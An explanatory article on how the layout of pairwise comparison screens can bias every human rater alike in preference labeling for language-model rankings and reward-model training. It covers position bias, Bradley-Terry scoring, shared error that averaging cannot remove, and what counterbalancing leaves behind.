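# How the Comparison Interface Biases Every Rater in Pairwise Preference Tasks

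## What a comparison screen does and how it can bias all raters at once

In a pairwise comparison, a person called the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better, and sometimes by how much. Developers of AI language models use these judgments to rank models by how often raters prefer one model's responses to another's. They also use them to train reward models, which learn from raters' choices to score responses. Developers then use the reward models to select another model's outputs or to train that model. Improving a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

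Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a public website where anyone can compare two models. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to set a consistent grading rubric for so many different people. Comparisons also pick up small differences. A person who would put two things in the same like-or-dislike category may still prefer one when they have to choose (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*).

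Raters on a project usually all compare responses on the same screen. If its layout biases one rater toward the response on the left, it may well bias the others the same way. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, calls the design of these interfaces more of an art than a science, because researchers have not studied the effect of subtle changes well.

### One comparison, from prompt to label

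Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" and two models have answered it. Response X is a short paragraph. Response Y has headings, a bulleted list of steps and a warning at the end not to use bleach.

Suppose the software puts the question at the top, X in a panel on the left and Y in a panel on the right. X fits in its panel but Y doesn't, so the rater must scroll to reach Y's bleach warning. Y's headings appear in large type because the software renders markdown, the plain-text notation that language models use for headings, bold type and lists. The answer control is below the panels and might be two buttons, a row of graded options or a slider. The rater reads some or all of both texts and picks "right is slightly better".

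Research screens from 2026 look much like this. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) puts the question at the top, two answers below it in random left-right order, each in a scrolling panel, and the judgment questions underneath. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) places two text boxes side by side and uses large boxes, type and line spacing, partly for readability and partly because it tracked where people looked. Many interface decisions are made for sensible reasons like these, which have nothing to do with which response is better.

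On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users write their own prompts. A user enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns which models they were, as described in Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Votes cast after the names appear do not count toward the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The 2024 version of the site also had buttons for "tie" and "both are bad".

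The rater clicks a place on the screen, so someone has to match that click to the response shown there. The six annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) chose between Response A, Response B and a tie, and the researchers later mapped those letters back to the models. In the carpet example, the record now contains "Y slightly better than X", but nothing about the left panel, the missing warning or the large headings unless the designer stored them too.

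In paid annotation, several people usually judge the same pair, so their answers have to be combined. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked their vendor to give each task to three to five annotators, who first rated each response separately and then chose among seven options. Six ran from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better), with no zero, to keep annotators from staying neutral. The seventh was for pairs in which neither response was valid. The researchers then averaged the three answers closest to one another and rounded the result. For example, answers of 1, 2 and 2 average 1.67, so the label is 2. They discarded tasks if even the closest three answers were more than two points apart or if the average rounded to zero, and used the rest as training data.

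### From many choices to a score

A single choice gives a winner but no score. The usual way to get scores out of many choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a quality score *s*, and the probability that X beats Y depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(X \text{ beats } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_X - s_Y)}}$$

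The Bradley-Terry model is simpler in log-odds. The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the other choice, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The log-odds that X beats Y are $s_X - s_Y$.

If X scores 1.2 and Y scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives X a 69% chance of winning. To convert that probability back to the score difference, divide 0.69 by 0.31 to get about 2.2, whose natural logarithm is about 0.8. Near log-odds of 0, which is a 50% chance, a shift of 0.1 in log-odds changes the probability by about 2.5 percentage points. When X already wins 90% of the time, the same shift changes it by less than one point.

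Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would have produced the same 69%, because comparisons don't measure absolute level. Cattelan notes that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. An interface therefore biases the result when it affects the two responses unequally. A grey font that makes both responses equally unpleasant to read lowers both scores and leaves the difference unchanged, though it may also make raters more careless, which pushes results toward 50:50.

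An analyst ranks models by finding the set of scores, one per model, that best predicts the recorded votes. *VisionArena* (2024), a collection of votes on models that work with images, uses logistic regression for this. Each vote is coded with a +1 for the model presented first and a −1 for the model presented second, and the only unknowns are the models' scores. The data therefore include the order, but the equation has no term for an advantage of coming first. If raters lean toward the first response, that lean either alters the models' scores or remains as noise.

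A reward model replaces the fixed score with a function *r* that takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a number. Training adjusts the function to make this quantity small over all the labeled pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

If the reward model scores the rater's chosen response 0.8 higher than the other, the loss is 0.37. If the rater had chosen the other response, the loss would be 1.17, and training would move the two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order. The reward model takes only the texts as input, not the panel, scroll bar or slider, so it learns any effect the screen had on the choice as if the text had caused it.

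### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Some errors are specific to one rater, who may hate bullet points, be tired or click the wrong button. These individual biases are the reason for asking more than one person. A shared bias pushes all raters in the same direction on the same item (one prompt with its two responses). If Y's bleach warning is out of sight for every rater, their opinions of Y are all liable to shift the same way.

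Treat each rater's judgment as a number and split its error into a shared part, identical for all raters of the item, and an individual part. Assume that the individual parts have nothing to do with one another or with the shared part. In the average over *n* raters the individual parts partly cancel, and their variance (their average squared size, when they average zero) shrinks to one *n*th. The shared part is the same number *n* times over, so its average is itself:

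$$\text{error variance of the average} = \text{shared variance} + \frac{\text{individual variance}}{n}$$

As a made-up example, let the shared error variance be 0.1 and the individual variance 0.9, so that a single rater's total is 1.0 and a tenth of it is shared. Averaging nine raters cuts the individual part to 0.1 and the total to 0.2, half of which is shared. A hundred raters, the number who judged every item in *Too Good to Be Real?*, would bring the total to 0.109, and no number of raters could bring it below 0.1. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to voters and finds that a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent members when the correlation between them is 0.1, as it is here.

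The formula covers shared bias that varies from item to item, as when cut-off text hurts the left response in one pair and the right response in the next. A bias of the same size and direction on every item shifts the whole average, and its square is added to the variance to give the mean squared error. Adding raters removes neither kind of bias. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), which applies a related formula to language models acting as judges, cautions that its measure captures shared fluctuations but not a constant shift.

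Agreement among raters cannot reveal a bias they all share, because it measures only how much their answers differ, and a shared bias doesn't make them differ. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence that labels are valid. Filtering out inconsistent answers doesn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest answers and dropped the tasks with a wide spread, their agreement statistic rose from 0.489 to 0.843 (1 would be perfect agreement). The filter reduced individual error, but if all the annotators of a task had leaned the same way, their answers would still have passed it.

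Collecting votes until a rating stabilizes has the same limit. Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes, according to its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. More votes change the rating little after that, but it may still be inaccurate.

### What the push sticks to

Shared biases from the screen differ in what they are attached to, and this decides what a designer can do about them.

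Some biases favor a position on the screen, whatever appears there. Raters might prefer the left panel, for example, because they read it first. Researchers call this a position bias, or an order effect when the positions are first and second in time.

Some interface effects follow a response whichever side of the screen it appears on. For example, if its last paragraph falls below the edge of the panel, that paragraph is hidden on either side. The effect of rendered headings also follows the response.

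The answer control can also bias raters. A card terminal that opens on a 15% tip may well collect different tips from one that opens on zero, even for the same meal. Similarly, a slider that starts near "left is better" can pull a rater who does not much care toward that answer. This effect comes from the scale and need not favor either response. For example, a slider that starts in the middle may just produce more lukewarm answers.

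To tell these apart, one can swap the two responses, keep everything else the same, and see whether the bias stays on the same side or moves with the response. Suppose X and Y are equally good, so raters using a neutral screen would choose X half the time. The percentages below are invented.

| What the screen does | X chosen when X is on the left | X chosen when X is on the right |
|---|---|---|
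| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Favors the left panel | 55% | 45% |
| Cuts off the end of Y | 55% | 55% |
| Starts the slider toward "left is better" | 55% | 45% |

The effect of panel position can also mix with effects tied to X itself. If X is chosen 60% of the time on the left and 50% on the right, roughly five of the ten points above 50% on the left are due to the panel, and the other five are due to X, whichever side it is on.

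The table leaves two ambiguities. The slider produces the same pattern as the left panel, because its ends refer to left and right and do not move with the responses. To separate the two effects, the designer can keep the responses in place and change where the slider starts. The second ambiguity is more serious. Quality also moves with the response, so if X wins 55% of the time in both positions, X may simply be the better answer. The swap shows that the cause moves with X, but not whether the cause is the words or how they are displayed. To find out, the designer has to show the same words in two ways, for instance by cutting Y off for some raters and showing it in full to others.

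### The choices a designer has to make

Nobody can build a comparison screen without settling most of the following, if only by accepting the defaults of the annotation software:

1. Which response goes on the left or comes first, which matters to the extent that raters favor a place.
2. How to balance the two orders: by showing each pair equally often both ways (counterbalancing) or by drawing the order by chance (randomization).
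3. Whether the responses stand side by side, one above the other, or appear one after the other.
4. What happens to a response that is too long for its space, which the software can cut off, collapse behind a button or let the rater scroll.
5. Whether markdown and code appear rendered or raw, and whether to adjust the ratings for style afterwards.
6. How many grades the answer scale has, whether it allows a tie, and where a slider starts. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from 2026, counts both the number of grades and the tie option among the choices that change the data.
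7. How to test the finished screen for a shared push, preferably before a reward model learns from its labels.

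## Deciding which response goes where: how strong position bias is in human raters

A comparison screen has to show one response on the left, on top or first. If raters choose partly by position, the response in the favored position gets extra votes regardless of its quality. Few studies have measured this in people who compare language models' answers, and they don't all measure the same thing. Together they suggest a bias of a few percentage points on an ordinary pair, and more when the two responses are about equally good.

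### A small lean toward the second response

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the 2024 dataset with the seven answer options, Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. In the rest, the averaged answer rounded to zero. Among the 7,118 decided tasks, Response 2 won 53.3%, a lean of 0.13 in log-odds. Chance alone would typically move that share by about 0.6 percentage points, so the 3.3-point gap from an even split is not due to chance.

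Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for Response 2's advantage. Annotators may have favored the response they saw later because it made a stronger impression (recency), or stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often. A modest imbalance between the models would be enough to produce the advantage without position bias. If the stronger of two models wins 70% of the time and supplied Response 2 in 58% of tasks, Response 2 would win 0.58 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 0.3, or about 53% of the time.

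The dataset's details are consistent with both a real quality difference and position bias. Before choosing, annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness, and Response 2 got the higher rating in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for Response 1. They therefore already favored Response 2 before the final choice, as one would expect if it was better on average. But they could see both responses when they gave those ratings, and may have rated the later one more generously.

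On the other hand, most of Response 2's lead comes from the weakest preferences. Annotators called Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 "slightly better" in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 points of the 5.1-point lead. Stronger preferences were nearly even, at 23.1% to 21.7%. If stronger models had supplied Response 2 more often, it should lead by at least as much among strong preferences as among slight ones. A lead found mostly in near-ties looks more like position bias. Testing this would require showing the same pairs in the opposite order.

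Wang and colleagues consider the gap too small to harm the labels much. That seems fair for the dataset as a whole, but less so for the "slightly better" labels, where Response 2 won 56% of the time.

### What flipped pairs can tell

Suppose raters judge each pair twice, once in each order, and can't call a tie. On some pairs they choose the same response both times, so their choice moves with it. On others they choose the left side both times, or the right side both times. Write *L* and *R* for the shares of pairs in those last two groups. Then

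$$\text{share of choices that go to the left} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{L - R}{2}$$

The consistency of the verdicts is 1 − *L* − *R*. It depends on the sum of *L* and *R*, while the bias depends on their difference. That is why consistency alone can't give the direction of a bias. In each row of this invented example, 90 of 100 verdicts survive the flip:

| Left both times | Right both times | Consistent | Left side's share of choices |
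|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 55% |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 45% |

The top row could come from raters who have no preference for either side but sometimes change their minds. But consistency limits how large the bias can be. With 90% consistency, neither side can get more than 55% of the choices.

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) ran this check on a large scale while comparing 30 models in ten Indian languages. Annotators worked on smartphones, saw two responses without the models' names, and chose A, B or a tie. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs, just under 2,000, with the two responses swapped. On average, over 90% of the verdicts stayed the same.

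Watts and colleagues also checked the direction of the bias by counting how often annotators chose A, B and the tie, and saw no particular lean to either side. This count is more informative than the one from HelpSteer2-Preference because they showed every model equally often as A and as B, so stronger models could not have been concentrated on one side. It is the best evidence so far that a group of human raters can have almost no position bias on average.

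Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, also showed raters each pair in both orders, but their result is harder to interpret. They hired 75 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and split them into 25 groups of three. Each group got one question and 15 pairs of answers to it. Each worker judged which answer in a pair was more coherent, once in each order, for a total of 30 choices with no tie option.

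The researchers counted a pair as biased if a worker chose the same position both times. The human figure was 0.20, or three of 15 pairs. They call this the "worst performance", which presumably means the larger of *L* and *R*, but they don't say which side it was.

A worker who flipped a coin every time would choose the left twice on 25% of pairs (*L* = 0.25) and the right twice on another 25% (*R* = 0.25). The human figure is below that, but the workers could still be biased. Workers who follow the content on 80% of pairs and always take the left on the rest have an *L* of 0.20 and an *R* of zero, so the left gets 60% of their choices. Workers who guess at random on 80% of pairs and follow the content on the rest have an *L* and an *R* of 0.20, so the left gets 50%. If 0.20 is the larger of the two average shares, the favored side got between 50% and 60% of all choices.

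Memory may also have lowered the figure, because all 30 of a worker's choices concerned the same question, and a worker who recognized a pair could have repeated the earlier answer. Koo and colleagues conclude that people are, on average, less biased judges than language models. By this measure the workers did better than Vicuna, a small open model that scored 0.32, but not better than GPT-4, which scored 0.17.

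Some newer and larger collections can't settle how strong position bias is, because a share of wins near 50% is evidence about raters only if "A" means the place where they saw the response. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) pooled 27,734 pairs from three sets of human preferences and assigned the names A and B at random after people had voted. In data prepared this way, B will win about half the time however strongly people leaned toward one side of the screen. Similarly, on Compar:IA, a French public comparison site, 49.94% of wins went to position A, but this is weak evidence about its voters because the paper on the site links the figure to the balanced construction of the release.

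### Choosing between identical things

When two options are identical, quality can't explain a preference for one of them. Psychologists have used such pairs to isolate the effect of position, though with goods and sounds instead of long texts.

The best-known case is in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. The written justifications that many annotation projects require would therefore not reveal a bias like this one.

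Amitay, Guiraud and colleagues (2013), in *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise*, did something similar with sound. They played listeners three tones in a row and asked which was the odd one out. The tones were identical, but the listeners didn't know that. Three cartoon characters on the screen opened their mouths in turn, from left to right, one for each tone. The analysis included 17 people, with 800 trials each.

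Without position bias, each tone would have received a third of the choices. Listeners chose the first tone 37.65% of the time, the second 33.75% and the third 28.60%. The first tone got 57% of the choices that went to either the first or the third. The software sometimes told listeners at random that they were right, but this feedback didn't explain the preference. Only one of the original twenty participants said afterwards that there had been no differences to hear.

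Shoppers in one study favored the last item in the row, while listeners in the other favored the first. In both studies, people chose unevenly even when they had no basis for a preference, and they usually believed they were responding to a real difference.

### Why close pairs suffer most

This is partly because, in the Bradley-Terry model, the same shift in log-odds changes more choices when the two responses are close in quality than when one is clearly better. For example, a shift of 0.2 toward the left response gives it 55% of the choices when the two are equally good.

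The position bias itself may also be larger on close pairs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the lean toward Response 2 is 0.22 in log-odds among the "slightly better" labels and 0.06 among the stronger ones. This suggests that annotators chose by position when they couldn't tell which response was better, since a fixed advantage for the second response would not produce that pattern.

An experiment in *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans* (Treviño, Medina-Coss y León and Haro, 2020) supports this idea. People saw a target image and a distractor side by side for one second, then pushed a joystick toward the side where the target had been. They had to wait longer after a wrong answer. The researchers made the task harder by blending the target into the distractor, and measured bias by how often people chose the same side several times in a row. This bias fell by 60% when the researchers made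 the images less alike.

They then added a step in which either side led to the same result. With this step, the similarity of the images did not affect the bias. The samples were small, with ten to fourteen people in these comparisons, and a joystick task is very different from reading two essays. But the result suggests that a clear difference in quality protects a label from position bias only if the rater has some reason to care about that difference. A rater who is paid the same for any answer might keep favoring one side even when one response is plainly better.

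This may also help explain the reassuring result from Watts and colleagues. They compared every model with every other, from GPT-4o down to small open models that performed badly in Indian languages, so many of the pairs must have been easy to judge. When annotators couldn't separate two responses, they could call a tie, which stays the same when the order is flipped. The annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference had to pick a winner unless neither response was valid.

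Designers should therefore be careful about reusing a bias figure from another project. A company that compares two versions of its own model, trained a week apart, will have far more pairs of responses close in quality than a study that compares the best model with the worst, so the same raters using the same screen could show a larger position bias.

### What could cause the lean

**Reading order.** People who read English will usually start with the left panel. They may then judge the second response against the first, or give the first more attention. If reading order causes the bias in this way, people who read Arabic, Hebrew or Urdu should favor the right panel. If they also favored the left, the cause would have to be something else, such as the position of the buttons. *PARIKSHA* can't test this, because all ten of its languages are read from left to right.

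**Recency.** A rater who has just finished the second response remembers it better than the first. This would favor the second response, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. For the stockings, Nisbett and Wilson suggested instead that shoppers may have a habit of looking around before they commit, so they pass over what they see first.

**Stopping early.** A rater who likes the first response may only skim the second. This would favor the first response only if it was good enough to stop at, since a rater who saw a bad one would have to read on. Because skimming saves effort, the effect should be larger for long responses and for people paid by the task. Koo and colleagues paid $2.50 for a batch of 30 comparisons and put a warning on the screen to read everything thoroughly.

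Stopping early can't fully explain the bias toward the first option. The listeners in Amitay and colleagues' experiment could not answer until all three tones had played, so deciding early saved them no time, but they still chose the first tone most often.

Those listeners answered by pressing one of three buttons with three fingers of the right hand, so a preference for one finger could have produced the same result as a preference for one tone. They also switched buttons between trials more often than chance would predict. Raters who click through hundreds of comparisons may well develop similar habits, such as feeling that it must be the right side's turn.

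Rewards can shape these habits too. When Treviño and colleagues rewarded one side for 60 trials at a time, people's one-sided runs increased about tenfold compared with blocks in which the rewarded side was random, as expected when that side was the right answer. Designers therefore have a reason to balance how often the better response appears on each side in practice questions as well as real ones. If it is on the left in eight of ten practice questions, new raters may learn to expect it there.

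Most of these explanations are hard to separate because the order in which raters encounter the responses usually matches their position. In the listening study, the first tone was also the one on the left. Koo and colleagues told their workers to open System A's answer before System B's, so the answer labeled A was always read first. To separate order from position, a designer could ask half the raters to open the right-hand response first. The bias comes from reading order if it moves to the right for those raters, and from screen position if it stays on the left.

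### Whether everyone leans the same way

All of this matters most if the bias is shared, because leans in different directions partly cancel in the average.

The listening study found both patterns. Fifteen of the 17 listeners preferred a particular position, and Amitay and colleagues note that individuals varied considerably, but the group as a whole favored the first tone. We can think of each listener's bias as a shared part plus a personal part, like the errors in the previous section.

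The personal part of the bias seems to be real and fairly lasting. Treviño and colleagues tested 14 people on different days and found that the strength of a person's side bias on one day accounted for 45% of the differences between people on another. A simple program could often tell participants apart by their patterns of bias. Lebovich, Darshan and colleagues (2019), in *Idiosyncratic Choice Bias Naturally Emerges from Intrinsic Stochasticity in Neuronal Dynamics*, also measured personal biases, in one perceptual task and one motor task. They argue that chance differences in the wiring of competing groups of neurons would produce such biases even in a perfectly symmetrical experiment. If so, there is no reason to expect two people to lean the same way.

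A position bias that all raters share affects the labels differently from biases that vary by rater. Majority voting amplifies a shared bias. If two responses are equally good and each rater has a 55% chance of choosing the left one, a single rater's label favors the left 55% of the time, the majority of three raters favors it 57.5% of the time, and the majority of nine favors it 62% of the time. A majority vote records only the winner, not the margin, so as the raters' individual errors cancel, their shared bias decides more of the close pairs. Adding raters therefore makes the labels look more reliable while increasing the effect of position on them.

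Now suppose the lean varies by rater, with half leaning left by one point of log-odds and half leaning right by the same amount. On equal pairs, the left response wins 50% of the time overall, so a count of A and B wins shows no bias. But each label still depends on who judged the pair. Take a response that should win 69% of the time, a quality score difference of 0.8. When it is on the left, raters who lean left choose it 86% of the time and raters who lean right choose it 45% of the time. Together they choose it 65% of the time, and an analyst would estimate a difference of 0.64 instead of 0.8. The better response still comes out ahead, but the raters' leans act like noise and make close results look closer.

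*PARIKSHA* found no overall lean toward either position, which could mean that individual raters had no lean or that their leans canceled out. The consistency figure makes strong individual leans less likely. But it doesn't rule them out if the verdicts that stayed the same were majorities of three raters, because opposite leans would already have partly canceled within each majority.

Personal leans also cancel out only if there are enough annotators. Suppose these leans average zero across the population, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. A random group of six annotators will then typically have an average lean of about 0.2 to the left or right, as large as the shared lean that led raters to choose the left response in 55% of equal pairs. Collecting another 10,000 labels from the same six people won't change the group's average lean. The same problem arises in a large project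 if a few fast workers produce most of the labels, because their leans count for far more than everyone else's.

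## What counterbalancing and randomization remove and what they leave

The usual remedy for position bias is to vary the order of the responses, either by showing each pair equally often in both orders (counterbalancing) or by choosing the order at random (randomization). The practice long predates language models. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, notes that researchers commonly use each order equally often to "balance out" its effects.

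Counterbalancing and randomization leave raters' biases unchanged. A rater who favors the left panel still does, but the bias now helps each response about half the time. How well this works depends on whether the left panel helps both responses equally and whether anyone uses the labels individually.

### A Bradley-Terry model with an order term

In 1977 the statisticians Davidson and Beaver added an order effect to the Bradley-Terry model. Let *D* be the difference in quality between X and Y, and let *d* be the advantage of coming first, both in log-odds. Then

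$$\text{log-odds that X wins} = \begin{cases} D + d & \text{when X comes first} \\ D - d & \text{when Y comes first} \end{cases}$$

"First" can also mean the response on the left or at the top. If raters favor the second response, *d* is negative. The same term describes home advantage in sport and the advantage of playing white in chess, so some of the best data on it come from games.

Suppose X is somewhat better than Y, with *D* = 0.4. On a neutral screen, X would win 59.9% of the time. The table shows the effect of increasing the advantage of coming first.

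| Advantage of coming first (*d*) | X wins when first | X wins when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 0.13 | 62.9% | 56.7% | 59.8% |
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 47.5% | 59.3% |
| 1.5 | 87.0% | 25.0% | 56.0% |

The overall lean in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was equal in size to a *d* of 0.13, but toward the second response. With a *d* of 1.5, raters would choose the first of two equally good responses 82% of the time.

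X's average stays above 50% in every row, and would for any *d*. Over both orders, X gets more than half the votes if it wins more often when it comes first than Y does when Y comes first. X's log-odds of winning in first place are *D* + *d* and Y's are −*D* + *d*, so X's are higher whenever *D* is positive. So if coming first adds the same amount to both responses' log-odds, and there are enough votes, the better response always gets more than half of them.

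But X's lead shrinks. In the last row, coming first raises X's win rate by 27 points and coming second lowers it by 35, because the same position bias changes fewer choices the further the win rate is from 50%.

For responses close in quality, the size of the loss has a simple formula. If *q* is the share of choices that the first response gets when the two are equally good, then

$$\text{fraction of the difference lost} \approx (2q - 1)^2$$

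Averaging loses 0.4% of the difference in log-odds when *q* is 53%, 4% when it is 60%, and about 40% when it is 82%. In the last row of the table, an analyst who converted the average of 56.0% back into log-odds would get 0.24 instead of 0.4. Because the loss grows with the square of *q*'s distance from 50%, a position bias of a few percentage points does almost no harm to a balanced average.

Baseball results show the same shrinkage. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a statistics package, fits the model to games among seven teams, first without a term for playing at home and then with one. The schedule was nearly balanced. Milwaukee, for example, played six or seven home games against each of the others. The estimated home advantage was 0.30, enough for the home team to win about 57% of games between equal teams. Including the term increased every team's lead over the weakest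 team, Baltimore, by between 2.4% and 3.3%. The formula gives a shrinkage of about 2% when the term is left out. These changes are far smaller than the margins of error on the scores.

### When the size of the lead matters

Shrinkage is a bigger problem for researchers who want to know how well people can tell two things apart. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) criticize the habit of pooling both orders in perception experiments. They argue that pooling makes sense only if people perform the same way in both, and they cite many experiments in which people didn't.

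The table above shows that pooling the two orders can hide position bias. An average win rate of 56.0% could come from a difference of 0.4 with a strong position bias, or from a difference of 0.24 with no bias. Reported separately by order, the win rates would be 87% and 25% in the first case and 56% in both orders in the second. *Does time ever fly or slow down?* makes a similar point about judgments of duration. In its model, the response curves for the two orders coincide when people have no decision bias and separate when they do.

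García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana attribute part of the problem to forced guesses. In their model, a person chooses an item only if they perceive a large enough difference, and is otherwise undecided. If the task doesn't allow "undecided" as an answer, the person has to guess, and guesses can follow a habit.

Suppose 40% of raters clearly prefer X, 20% clearly prefer Y, and 40% can't decide, and four out of five undecided raters pick the first response. X then gets 72% of the choices when it comes first and 48% when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 60%, the same share X would get if the undecided raters split evenly, so swapping the order cancels their tendency to pick the first response. But the average still includes their guesses, which pull X's share below the 67% it gets among raters with a preference.

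This matters less for ranking models than in a perception laboratory, because the order of the models stays the same. It matters more when someone reads the win rate as a measure of how much better one model is, or compares win rates from two interfaces with different amounts of position bias. A redesign that reduced the bias would make every lead look bigger even if the models hadn't changed.

### When coming first helps one response more than the other

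So far *d* has been the same for both responses, but it might differ for ordinary reasons. In the carpet example, suppose raters read the first response properly and skim the second. If Y comes second, they will still get its gist from the headings, but if X comes second, they may miss its point because it is a plain paragraph. X therefore gains more from coming first.

Let coming first be worth *a* to X and *b* to Y. X's log-odds are then *D* + *a* when it comes first and *D* − *b* when it comes second. The same two numbers can be written as

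$$\left(D + \frac{a - b}{2}\right) \pm \frac{a + b}{2}$$

The part after the ± sign changes sign when the responses swap places, so it behaves like the common advantage *d* and cancels except for some shrinkage. The part in brackets is the same in both orders, so half the difference between *a* and *b* remains after counterbalancing and looks like extra quality in X. It is half because each response comes first only half the time.

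If X and Y are equally good, with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, X wins 64.6% of the time when it appears first and 45.0% when it appears second, for an average of 54.8%. If X were slightly worse than Y, with *D* = −0.1, it would still win 52.4% of the time on average across the two orders, but only 47.5% on a neutral screen. The balanced design would then favor X even though Y is better, and collecting more votes would not correct the error.

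Swapping the sides does not reduce an effect that stays with the response. If the screen cuts off the end of Y and this lowers Y's log-odds of being chosen by 0.2, X's log-odds rise by 0.2 whichever side it is on. X's log-odds are *D* + 0.2 + *d* in one order and *D* + 0.2 − *d* in the other, so averaging the two orders cancels only *d*. The next table compares several situations. X and Y are equally good in all but the last.

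| What is going on | X wins when first | X wins when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coming first is worth 0.4 to both | 59.9% | 40.1% | 50.0% |
| Cut-off text costs Y 0.2 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Coming first is worth 0.6 to X and 0.2 to Y | 64.6% | 45.0% | 54.8% |
| Coming first is worth 0.4 to both, and cut-off text costs Y 0.2 | 64.6% | 45.0% | 54.8% |
| Coming first is worth 0.4 to both, and X is better by 0.2 | 64.6% | 45.0% | 54.8% |

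The last three rows are identical. Swapping produces two win rates for a pair, which aren't enough to determine three unknowns (*D*, *a* and *b*), let alone the effect of the cut-off text as well. A slider that starts toward "left is better" belongs with the top row.

Some evidence, though not from people reading text, suggests that the way options are presented can change both the effects that counterbalancing removes and those it leaves. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* compares two monkeys' choices when two offers appeared together and when they appeared one after the other. When the offers appeared in sequence, both animals favored the second one. The measured value of one option relative to the other also rose, most of all where it was already high, and this pattern appeared in both orders. Averaging the orders would have removed the preference for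 the second offer but not the change in relative value.

### Separate scores for first and second place

An analyst comparing three or more models can check whether some gain more than others from having their response shown first. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe a method for sports that gives each team one score for home games and another for away games, as if it were two teams. Applying this method to language models gives each model one score for when its response appears first and another for when it appears second.

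These scores can reveal unequal advantages, but they don't show which score measures quality. If raters read the first response carefully and skim the second, the first-place scores are presumably better. If raters too readily believe whatever they read first, the second-place scores may be better. In the example with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, X and Y have equal second-place scores, but X's first-place score is 0.4 higher than Y's. The balanced average is near 0.2, the midpoint of these two differences, and the vote counts don't show whether it is closer to the truth than either.

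Separate scores also need a lot of data. With 1,000 votes in each position, a model that wins about half its comparisons has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points on the difference between its two win rates, so an extra gain of one or two points from appearing first would be hard to detect. Butler and Whelan note that a single order effect often fits the data, but perhaps only because there isn't enough data to show that the effect differs between competitors. In a small dataset, a model may win every comparison in which it appears first, and its best-fitting score for that position is then infinite.

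Chess has enough games to show that white's advantage grows slightly with the players' strength. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, analyzed 24,888 games from 14 US Chess Opens with a model that lets white's advantage depend on the average strength of the two players. White wins 54.5% of decisive games between two average players and 55.4% between two strong ones.

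In Glickman's model, white gives both players in a given game the same advantage, so balancing colors would still leave the stronger player ahead. But the same pattern of wins and losses would appear if white helped the stronger player slightly more, and balanced results would then slightly exaggerate the gap between the players. The difference is tiny in chess. We can't assume it is tiny for language models, because the responses that gain most from a careful first reading aren't necessarily the best ones.

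### Random order with few raters

Everything above assumes that X comes first exactly half the time, which counterbalancing guarantees but randomization does not. If four raters judge a pair and the software flips a coin for each, two raters see each order 37.5% of the time (6 of the 16 equally likely sequences). Half the time, three raters see one order and one sees the other. In the remaining 12.5% of pairs, all four see the same order, and nothing in that pair's votes offsets the position bias.

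If two responses are equally good and *d* is 0.4, the one shown first gets about 60% of the choices. If all four raters see response X first, X's expected share is about 60%. If three of them do, it is about 55%. Adding more pairs to the dataset doesn't change the expected share for any pair already in it.

With an odd number of raters, counterbalancing can't split the two orders equally within a pair, but it still reduces the bias. If two of three raters see X first, X wins the majority vote 55% of the time. If all three do, it wins 65% of the time. Random ordering gives all three raters the same order in a quarter of pairs, while counterbalancing never does.

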